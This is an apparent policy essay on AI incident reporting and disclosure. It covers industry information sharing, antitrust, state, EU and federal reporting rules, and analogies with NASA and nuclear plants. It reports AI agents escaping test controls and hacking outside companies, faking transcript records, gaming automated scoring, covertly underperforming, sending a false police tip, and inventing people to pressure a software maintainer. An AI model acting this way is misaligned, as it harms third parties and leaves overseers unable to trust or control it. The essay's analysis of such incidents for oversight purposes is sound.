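In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information. *FMF Information Sharing* lists weaknesses such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data, threats from people trying to gain unauthorised access to models, and "capabilities of concern". These capabilities include acting autonomously and abilities that could help someone build biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. A model's escape from a test environment could plausibly be covered by the agreement.

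The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement doesn't appear to require members to report incidents. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes sharing between members as voluntary. The Forum's slides on information sharing treat incident reporting as a separate activity, in which a company informs an authority within a set time. Members may also brief governments, but the Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes this as voluntary too, and says companies need clearer protections to encourage sharing.

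Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have used the agreement to exchange security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing ways to detect distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers to copy its abilities. The blog post *Frontier Model Forum*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, says the three wanted to stop Chinese competitors from copying their models.

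These known uses mostly concern outsiders who attack or misuse models. Such information is easier to share because the company reporting an attack is its victim, and all the members want to stop the attacker. A developer reporting that its own agent broke into another company has to admit a mistake.

The summer of 2026 was a good test of the agreement because all four developers affected by Irregular's open connections belonged to the Forum. In the public accounts, however, the warnings came from Irregular or from the developers' public statements. Members may also have shared warnings through the Forum, but nobody has said so publicly.

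### The planned standards body

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning a standards body, apparently to be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They intend to create it without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The Information also reported that the talks began before Amodei's public call for coordination.

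The published accounts don't say whether members would have to share incidents, or with whom. The body could require each member to warn the others within a week of finding a failure their models might also have. It could instead set only testing standards, which wouldn't help a developer learn of a rival's failure. A reporting rule would solve the free-rider problem only if the body could check for unreported failures and penalise members that hid them.

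### What competition law might forbid

American antitrust law allows companies to discuss safety, but it forbids competitors to fix prices, divide up markets or, in many cases, jointly refuse to deal with someone. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

A plain account of what went wrong in a test probably carries little legal risk. The risk grows if the account also reveals prices, release dates or the abilities of an unreleased model. It grows further if the developers respond by agreeing to delay their next models until everyone has fixed the failure, because that would reduce competition.

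The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of antitrust experts about that harder case. Hardly any wanted Congress to write an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the competition authorities, such as letters from the Justice Department on specific plans. One expert pointed out that a Supreme Court ruling on professional engineers arguably stops courts from weighing other kinds of benefit against harm to competition. If so, an agreement to delay models could be illegal even if it made them safer.

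OpenAI doesn't think it needs a waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, cited the airline industry as a precedent, Claims Journal reported. That view applies better to exchanging incident reports than to a joint slowdown. If he had the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in mind, though, the comparison is loose, because aviation workers report to a government agency that acts as an intermediary between the airlines.

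Just Security argues instead that fear of antitrust law has limited cooperation on risks from the models themselves. It also says US companies aren't working together to stop distillation, which seems to contradict the reports from April. Both could be true if companies share information about attackers but hesitate to act on it together, for example by all refusing to serve the same customer.

### The Banks-Schiff bill

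A 2015 law lets companies share information about ordinary cyberattacks without antitrust liability, although Roll Call reports that political objections have helped delay a long-term renewal. The Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) argues that no similar law covers risks specific to AI.

In July 2026, Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act to fill the gap. It would let AI companies share information and coordinate their defences against certain risks, including the theft or distillation of models by foreign adversaries, help with weapons of mass destruction, and attacks on critical infrastructure. Claims Journal reports that it also covers loss of control over AI systems. It is less clear whether it would cover a less obvious failure, such as a model secretly doing poor safety research.

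A summary from the Office of Senator Adam Schiff (2026) lists the exemption's limits. Price-fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts and monopolisation would stay illegal. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before any coordinated action, and they would bear the burden of proving that they qualified. According to an unofficial summary by PRIA, a legislation-tracking service, companies could also agree to delay or limit AI.

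The bill would permit sharing without requiring it. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI said in a statement released by the Office of Senator Adam Schiff that companies able to coordinate without legal risk "lose the excuse for staying silent". But the bill would not change their commercial reasons for staying silent.

It is uncertain whether the proposed antitrust exemption will pass. On 15 September, Claims Journal cited a person familiar with the matter as saying that Congress had added the proposal to the annual defence bill, but described the odds of any AI proposal passing in 2026 as slim. Two days later, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year, before further negotiations.

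### Outsiders and silence

A few large companies that control a standards body can use its safety rules to keep out smaller competitors. If the three companies behind the planned standards body required tests that cost tens of millions of dollars, they could afford the tests but most start-ups couldn't. One of the Chamber's experts warned of a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications".

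Excluding some developers would also slow full discovery. xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot aren't among the Forum's six members. If their models share a failure with a member's, a warning that stays inside the Forum won't reach them. NASA avoids this by publishing anonymous records that anyone can read. An AI body could do the same, but developers could then benefit from its warnings without joining or contributing their own.

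A private channel could even slow public disclosure. Developers that have warned one another may feel they have done enough, or may agree to keep a shared failure secret, much as the three German carmakers did with their small fluid tanks. Gal-Or and Ghose add that firms might also use meetings about security to coordinate prices.

The Banks-Schiff bill's requirement to notify the Justice Department would make a secret agreement riskier. But according to PRIA, the bill would also protect what companies submit from public disclosure, so officials could learn of a failure while customers and outside researchers did not. Under the planned standards body, even officials would depend on what the three companies chose to tell them, unless a separate law required a report.

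## Legal duties to report incidents

California and the European Union require frontier developers to report some dangerous failures to officials, and New York will from January 2027. A legal duty weakens the free-rider problem, because a developer can no longer legally keep quiet while its rivals report. But each law covers only certain failures, and none ensures that a report reaches other developers whose models may have the same failure.

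### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Since January 2026, their developers have had to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
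2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

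SB 53 separately requires developers with revenue above $500 million to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months. Officials may therefore learn of a danger before it causes an incident, but only if the company has recognised it.

Only developers have a duty to report. Irregular, the contractor whose tests let several companies' models onto the internet, knew in July 2026 that more than one customer had the problem, but as a tester it had no duty under SB 53 to tell California. Anyone may report voluntarily, but LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the law doesn't protect evaluation companies from retaliation if they do. A tester that reported its customer could lose the contract.

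### The European Union's AI Act and code of practice

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. It defines these as incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

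The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how developers can meet the EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents. Signing it is voluntary, and developers that don't sign can show in other ways that they comply with the Act. A first report is due within two days if a model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, according to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting* (2025) gives deadlines of up to 15 days for other incidents. The developer then sends updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

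The code also requires signatories to look for incidents in news reports, research papers and public databases, and to give users and companies that build on their models a clear way to report problems. This could speed up first discovery, because a developer may learn of a failure from a customer before its own testers notice it.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's law closely. Both states use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, according to the law firm Wiley's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) requires the same short report as California: the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model.

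New York's law differs mainly in its shorter deadline, which is 72 hours according to *New York Finalizes the RAISE Act* (2026), an article in The Machine Herald, an AI-written news site. The Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and may pass them to other parts of government, including the attorney general, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

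| | Deadline | Who receives the report | How other developers might learn of it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised annual report from 2027 | January 2026 |
| EU | 2 to 15 days under the code | The Commission's AI Office | No routine sharing | August 2025 |
| New York | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Department of Financial Services | Annual report from 2028 | January 2027 |

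The Commission could not enforce the EU duties until 2 August 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). That was 12 days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

Other states may follow. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on putting SB 53 into practice, states that the law has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois.

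### The federal steps of October 2026

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on US government websites. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that a few days later the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for meeting these demands. The task force therefore demanded immediate disclosure before developers had a set procedure for it.

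On 16 October, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced agents. The last three, as Hale (2026) lists them in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's preferred term for advanced AI.

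NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines two kinds of event. One is a control incident, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the rules, controls or security measures its operator set to limit the task or preserve human oversight. Such an incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The agencies don't count actions that an attacker tricked the agent into taking, for example by hiding instructions in text it reads, because they treat those actions as instructed.

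A control near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but didn't become one. This is narrower than the ordinary meaning of a near miss. Under the federal definition, an agent's escape from a test is a full incident even if it hurts nobody, though most people would call it a near miss.

The agencies deferred work on a scale for scoring incident severity. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin dated 2 November, also lists incident information sharing as an area that still needs work.

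### How the definitions apply to the failures of 2026

California officials said the Hugging Face intrusion didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Judging by the law's wording, the categories for stolen weights and loss of control didn't apply because they require an injury, and the intrusion isn't known to have injured anyone. Its damage was also far below the level that counts as a catastrophe.

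The remaining ground for reporting is deception. OpenAI's agents got past the controls meant to keep them offline by exploiting a software flaw, and it is debatable whether that counts as deceiving OpenAI. Even if it does, the incident would qualify only if the way they did it showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

OpenAI notified EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by the research organisation GovAI. An intrusion into another company's systems fits the EU code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches much better than it fits any of California's categories. But the notification doesn't prove that OpenAI had to report, because a company may report as a precaution.

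None of the deadlines covers the time before a developer notices a failure. In another case, a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Hoefer reports that Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. California's 15 days run from the developer's discovery of an incident, so even if the tip had been serious enough to report, the law would not have shortened the two months before Anthropic noticed it.

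The table applies the definitions to the main failures of 2026. Apart from the California officials' statement and OpenAI's two reports to the EU, the answers are interpretations of the wording, not official rulings. The answers would probably have been the same under New York's law as under California's if New York's had been in force.

| Failure | Reportable in California? | Reportable under the EU code? | Federal definition |
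|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | No, officials said | OpenAI notified the authorities | Control incident |
| Break-ins during Irregular's tests | Probably not | Possibly, as cybersecurity breaches | Probably a control incident |
| OpenAI agents on a German wiki | Probably not | OpenAI filed a report | Control incident |
| Claude's visa applications | No | Probably not | Control incident |
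| Claude's false police tip | No | Probably not | Control incident |
| Accidental training on written reasoning | No | No | Possibly a near miss |
| GPT-6 Astra's covert underperformance | Debatable | Probably not | Debatable |

The break-ins during Irregular's tests are a borderline case under the federal definition because the testers had told the models to attack. But they hadn't told them to attack real companies, and the definition includes limits an operator leaves implicit. GPT-6 Astra misled OpenAI about the quality of its own work, but it isn't clear that this subverted any control or monitoring system.

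Definitions of an incident that are based on an agent's actions can miss mistakes such as accidental training on written reasoning. No agent broke a rule in that case, because the mistake was in the developers' training software. More than one developer made it, so an early warning from one could have been very useful to the others.

### What happens after a developer reports

Reporting a failure can speed up full discovery only if officials tell the other developers what to look for. It can't speed up first discovery, because a developer has to find the failure before it can report it.

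California's law does not provide for this. Officials may send reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets or security. The reports are exempt from public-records requests.

Suppose four developers share a failure that qualifies as a critical safety incident. One discovers it on 20 January 2027 and reports it to California on 4 February, just within the deadline. The state's next annual report is due on 1 January 2028, nearly 11 months later. If each of the other three finds the failure at a rate of 0.1 a month, the chance that all three will have found it on their own by the time the report is due is only about 30 percent. The report may not help any developer that still hasn't found the failure, because it will contain only anonymised, aggregated information.

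Faster sharing would remove most of the plural industry's disadvantage. In the earlier illustration, where four developers search the same way and share nothing, full discovery takes 20.8 months on average. If the first developer to find the failure reported it within 15 days, officials warned the others two weeks later, and each needed a month to check its model, full discovery would take about 4.5 months. A sole developer with the same staff would still take only 2.5 months, but the gap would shrink from 18 months to 2.

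A useful warning doesn't have to reveal how a company trains its models. A brief account of OpenAI's failure was enough to prompt Anthropic's search in July, so officials could send a similar description within days and leave the investigation of causes for later.

Developers in other countries may also need the warning. At an online meeting of leaders on 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents, modelled on aviation. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reports that interested countries would agree on common incident categories and on what information to share, then test ways to exchange it securely. Wong wanted the pilot to include lessons from near misses that don't trigger existing reporting rules. He also noted that governments and businesses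 see failures in the AI models they use, while most knowledge about the models' safety comes from the developers.

Common categories would make reports from different countries easier to compare. But a government that received a foreign report would still have to warn the developers in its own country for them to learn of the incident.

### What a reporting duty should cover

GovAI's brief makes seven recommendations for improving the state and EU rules:

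1. Require developers to report near misses.
2. Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it possible to identify more reliably whose agent was responsible.
5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbours to encourage candid, early reports.
7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they make them, and ensure that lessons reach the rest of the industry.

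The last recommendation matters most for full discovery in a plural industry. The others affect how many failures officials hear about and how much anyone can learn from them.

A duty to report near misses would have covered far more of the events of 2026, but it could also overwhelm officials. Developers and outside researchers were reviewing tens of thousands of episodes in September. NASA handled even more aviation reports in 2023, so a dedicated body can handle that many. It would still help if developers filed one report for each type of failure, with a count of occurrences, because other developers need to know about the type, not every repetition.

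Requiring developers to report near misses could also give them a reason to look for problems less carefully, so the rule would work better alongside a minimum standard for monitoring.

Reporting laws need to cover tests and internal use because so many of the year's serious failures occurred before release. SB 53 isn't limited to released models, and its report form includes a question about internal use. The larger obstacle in California is the amount of harm required before an incident must be reported. SB 53 sensibly exempts tests designed to provoke deception, since developers would otherwise have to report their own successful safety tests. A good rule would keep that exception but cover behaviour the testers didn't intend, such as an agent leaving a hacking test and attacking a real company.

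Independent investigation would help when a developer's own account is incomplete or too favourable. Google described Gemini's intrusions as "mistaken identity", and outsiders could do little to check this. Federal agencies recommend working with independent auditors, but critics think OpenAI and Anthropic already rely too heavily on a small group of little-known organisations such as METR and Redwood Research (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

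Investigations can take months, so officials shouldn't wait for one to finish before warning other developers. The EU code already has suitable stages, with an early report, regular updates and a final analysis of the cause, but it has no step in which officials pass on the lesson from the early report to other developers.

Identifying the responsible developer and preserving data both affected detection in 2026. Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had broken in until OpenAI came forward, and Anthropic's staff found the January incident only by examining old transcripts in August. A company that deleted its transcripts after six months could not have found the incident this way.

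Some of the pressure for a stronger law comes from OpenAI, which the law would bind. In August, it asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). A company that already expects to disclose its failures has a commercial reason to want such a law, because its rivals would have to disclose theirs too.

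### Safe harbours and penalties

A candid incident report includes what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. Hoefer points out that this information could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next failure. A safe harbour would limit how plaintiffs and prosecutors could use it.

Suppose disclosing a failure would cost a developer $50 million, including $15 million in fines and damages based on its own report. Hiding the failure carries a 15 percent chance of exposure, which would cost $250 million. The expected cost of hiding it is therefore $37.5 million, so a developer that cares only about money would hide it.

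California's maximum penalty for failing to report is $1 million per violation, which would add only $150,000 to the expected cost of hiding. The penalty would have to exceed $83 million to change the developer's decision. A safe harbour that removed the $15 million would cut the cost of disclosure to $35 million, and the developer would report.

The figures are invented, but they show why a small penalty may do little when the chance of exposure is low. If better detection by outsiders raised that chance from 15 to 21 percent, hiding would cost more than disclosing even without a penalty or a safe harbour.

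The case for penalties is that a safe harbour can weaken the incentive to prevent failures. A developer that expects protection whenever it reports may take more risks, and the people it harms may get no compensation.

The law can both punish developers that stay silent about incidents and protect those that report them. It can bar officials from using a company's report to punish the conduct it describes, while still letting them act on evidence from victims or other witnesses. Protection in aviation is also limited, since pilots who report avoid penalties only for unintentional violations that meet certain conditions.

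Existing laws offer AI developers much less protection. SB 53 exempts reports from public-records requests but gives no immunity for what they reveal. In New York, the Department of Financial Services may hand a report directly to the attorney general. Matias and Zhang argue that the RAISE Act gives some of those involved a reason to avoid reporting. The European Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* cautions that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice.

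### Whether investigations have discouraged disclosure

American authorities are now testing how developers respond when legal action follows disclosure. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026. The agency reportedly sought documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that the FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

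California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, went further and subpoenaed OpenAI, CBS News reported in *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. On 16 November he sued the company, alleging that its lack of safeguards had led to the Hugging Face intrusion, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

OpenAI publicly disclosed the intrusion two days after its own security alert. State officials later said the intrusion fell below the reporting threshold, but the state still sued over it. A company can therefore be sued over a failure too minor to trigger a legal duty to report, and it gets no protection if it reports the failure voluntarily. Its lawyers may well advise it to say as little as possible.

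There is no public evidence so far that the investigations have discouraged disclosure. Anthropic disclosed its fourth containment failure in September and Claude's actions on government websites in October. OpenAI published its findings on covert underperformance on 4 November, after the FTC confirmed its subpoenas.

These disclosures are only weak evidence that legal pressure does no harm, because nobody can count the failures companies have not disclosed. The November report also described poor work inside OpenAI, and disclosing that carries less legal risk than admitting to another break-in. A developer might keep publishing such research findings while disclosing less about incidents with outside victims.

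Legal caution can also affect how hard a company looks for failures. Reuters' sources said OpenAI's legal advisers had resisted a wider investigation of the wiki posts, but OpenAI denied this. If the sources are right, fear of liability can delay discovery as well as disclosure, and a safe harbour that protected only completed reports would come too late to help.

Comparing how quickly and fully developers disclose break-ins before and after the lawsuit would provide better evidence, but by early December the suit was less than three weeks old, too recent to allow this.

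## Whether one developer under outside scrutiny could do as well

Even with prompt legal reporting, the four developers in the last illustration took about two months longer to reach full discovery than a single developer with the same staff. Some people would build all frontier models in one place, where outsiders could watch closely.

### Proposals for a single project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the US government would be running the country's main AI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought private companies couldn't protect their secrets from China, and that a secure lead would give the project some months to spend on safety. Later that year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. The programme would aim to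 reach artificial general intelligence first, so it might leave no more time for finding failures than competition does.

In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium. It would be the only body in the world allowed to build advanced AI, so that everyone else could stop.

In a Forethought note on merging the Western developers, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson find it very unclear whether a merger would be good overall. They tentatively guess it would be bad, because it would concentrate too much power. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned that an American Manhattan Project for AI would provoke rival states to retaliate.

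This debate is mostly about war, theft and power. It has much less to say about how soon anyone would notice a model misbehaving.

### The strongest case for concentration

A sole developer can copy most of the advantages that a plural industry has under the five premises, including varied search methods and comparisons between products. It can also have a separate internal team attack its unreleased models, which rivals in a plural industry can't do because they never see each other's unreleased models. It has no rivals to warn, so it needs to disclose failures only to the public, officials and outside researchers.

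A sole developer would also have less to hide from those outsiders, because it would have no competitors to protect its research from. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A national project, however, would still want to keep the same details from foreign governments, and could classify them.

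A single developer would face less pressure to release early, so it would have more time for testing and could have more money for it. If four companies each spend $10 billion training a frontier model, a single company with their combined budget could train one for $10 billion and have $30 billion left. But nothing obliges it to spend the savings on safety. In Jo's model of web browsers, a monopolist spends nothing on security because its users cannot switch to another browser. The motive to spend on safety would have to come from the government or the developer's own staff.

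With a single developer, a regulator would have only one organisation to learn about. Suppose the regulator has 40 inspectors, and each developer's systems are so complicated that six inspectors are needed full time just to keep up with how they work. With four developers, 16 inspectors remain to look for failures, or four at each company, whereas with one developer 34 remain.

Fewer training runs also mean fewer chances for something to go wrong. If each run has a 5 percent chance of producing a dangerous failure that testing misses, and the runs are independent, four runs have an 18.5 percent chance of producing at least one, compared with 5 percent for a single run. Wider exposure reduces this advantage, because a failure in the only frontier model reaches every user. If four developers each have a quarter of the users, the average share of users exposed is 5 percent in both industries.

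This argument's weak point is its assumption that a sole developer would recognise a danger it was free to investigate. Organisations without domestic rivals have sometimes had evidence of a danger for years without recognising it.

### NASA and the foam

The space shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. Sixteen days earlier, about 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and made a hole in the left wing. Hot gas entered through the hole when the shuttle returned.

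NASA was the only operator of space shuttles, and it had known since the first flights that the fuel tank shed foam. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported in August 2003 that the original design rules did not allow the tank to shed debris, but that foam had come off on more than 80 percent of the 79 missions for which the board had usable pictures. In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank hit a booster rocket, and managers still cleared the next two flights, the second of which was Columbia's last.

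Each safe return made the foam seem less dangerous. The sociologist Diane Vaughan had called this the "normalization of deviance" in her study of the 1986 Challenger accident, and the board found the same pattern. But the safe returns were weak evidence that the foam was harmless. If foam had a 1 in 100 chance of destroying a shuttle on any flight, NASA would still have had a 32 percent chance of completing the 112 flights before Columbia's last without losing a shuttle to foam.

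The day after Columbia launched, engineers saw on film that foam had struck the shuttle. They asked three times for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers didn't pursue the requests. The accident investigation board found that engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have been asking for proof that it was safe. It considered NASA's culture as much a cause of the accident as the foam.

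NASA had no competitor but was still under pressure to hurry. It had promised to deliver a major section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and the board concluded that this deadline had influenced managers. A national AI project racing China would also face deadlines.

NASA also had outside scrutiny from the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after the Apollo fire of 1967. In April 2002 the panel's outgoing chair, Richard Blomberg, told Congress that he had never been as concerned about shuttle safety. But he was worried about ageing facilities and postponed upgrades rather than the foam, which kept falling. NASA's internal safety staff depended on funding from the programme they were supposed to check. The board recommended a technical authority with its own funding and no responsibility for schedules or costs.

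A second shuttle operator might have treated the foam differently, and NASA would then have had to explain why it was still flying. The second operator might just as easily have been reassured by NASA's record. Columbia is one accident, so we can't infer from it how often sole operators fail in this way. It does show that discovering a danger takes more than looking, because NASA had found the foam but had nobody with the standing to insist that it was dangerous.

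### Nuclear plants that inspect each other

The American nuclear industry had many operators but, for decades, little direct competition. Most utilities were regional monopolies with regulated prices, so they did not lose customers by telling another utility about a fault.

They still failed to share warnings, so removing competition was evidently not enough. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was at low power and suffered no damage. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, urged the company to warn its other customers, but it sent no clear warning. Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, another Babcock & Wilcox plant. The operators made the same mistake, and part of the core melted.

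The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. It does two things that bear on detection:

1. It collects reports of unusual events from every plant, picks out those that could happen elsewhere, and tells the other plants what to check.
2. About every two years, it sends a team that includes staff from other utilities to inspect each plant. The team grades the plant, and INPO shows the grades to the industry's chief executives in private. The plants' insurer takes them into account when it sets premiums.

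Joseph Rees, who wrote a 1994 history of INPO, called the utilities "hostages of each other" because an accident at one plant could close every plant. But shaming executives sometimes worked only with help from the state. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down because operators were sleeping on duty. INPO's president then told the utility's board that its management was to blame, and the top executives soon left.

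The industry's record improved greatly. In 2010, INPO's president, James Ellis, told the commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill that a typical reactor had gone from about seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s to none. Federal rules also became stricter over the same period and operators gained experience, so INPO doesn't deserve all the credit. Both INPO and federal inspectors also missed a large hole that acid had eaten in the steel lid of the Davis-Besse reactor, until workers found it in 2002.

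Lack of competition doesn't seem to explain the improvement either. About half of the country's reactors later passed from regulated utilities to companies that sold power at market prices. The economist Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that safety at those plants improved after the sales. By then both INPO and the federal regulator were inspecting every plant.

INPO is therefore better evidence for compulsory sharing and inspection than for a single operator. It also depends on visiting inspectors who know what to look for because they run reactors elsewhere. If one organisation built all the frontier models, it would lack such inspectors, because nearly everyone with recent experience of building such models would work there.

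### Six days at OpenAI

For a single developer without peers, outside evaluators are the obvious substitute. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what three such evaluators were able to do at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach.

Two of the investigators came from METR and one from Redwood Research. OpenAI first invited them for two days, from the evening of 29 July. They returned on 5–6 August and 15–16 August, for a total of six days on site. They published on 26 August. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models.

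The extra visits gave the investigators more complete evidence. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that the set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied another 1,196, with some overlap. They also received a copy of the agents' message board. To test whether the new transcripts covered the episode, they picked 100 of the board's messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board.

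Their account is far more detailed than anything an outsider could have got from Hugging Face's logs. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and some 700 joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the automated scoring. At least 7 percent of the transcripts contained faked records, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The fakes were small tests, but they showed that the agents had learned to alter the transcripts a company relies on to find misbehaviour.

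OpenAI limited the investigators to events from 26 June to 13 July. They could not examine the earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, how well OpenAI had investigated, or what it planned to fix. They also could not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern or how training had produced it, which are the two questions another developer would most want answered before searching its own models.

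OpenAI could also redact anything that wasn't already public, and it limited the report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves or run the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away. They spoke to nine researchers in some depth.

Wijk and colleagues had over a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they had to leave most of the reading to an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5 percent of the agents in the incident ran on that same model. The model made mistakes and tended to adopt the agents' point of view, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. A rival developer's model could provide a second reading if the first developer agreed to share the transcripts, but a sole developer has no rival.

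The investigation began eight days after OpenAI told the public, so it played no part in the initial discovery. Nobody had asked METR or Redwood to watch the tests as they ran.

### Evaluators' own accidents

Evaluators also have failures to disclose. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had one in July 2026 during a hacking test. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards for the test.

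According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran its tests 122 times across seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

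The behaviour started on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and within an hour they had stopped every run. AISI acknowledged that its monitoring wasn't built to watch tests as they ran, that some tasks wrongly suggested to the agents that no permitted solution existed, and that it had kept allowing internet access after models became more capable. It also admitted that it didn't reconsider that risk quickly enough, a milder version of what happened with NASA's foam. The settings were common among testers, so having many organisations in the field hadn't prevented the problem.

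The news was public by 4 August, when Axios published *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In October, AISI (2026) followed up with a study of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did, and Anthropic analysed the behaviour separately. Two organisations with different interests had then examined the same failure, which rarely happens when a developer tests privately.

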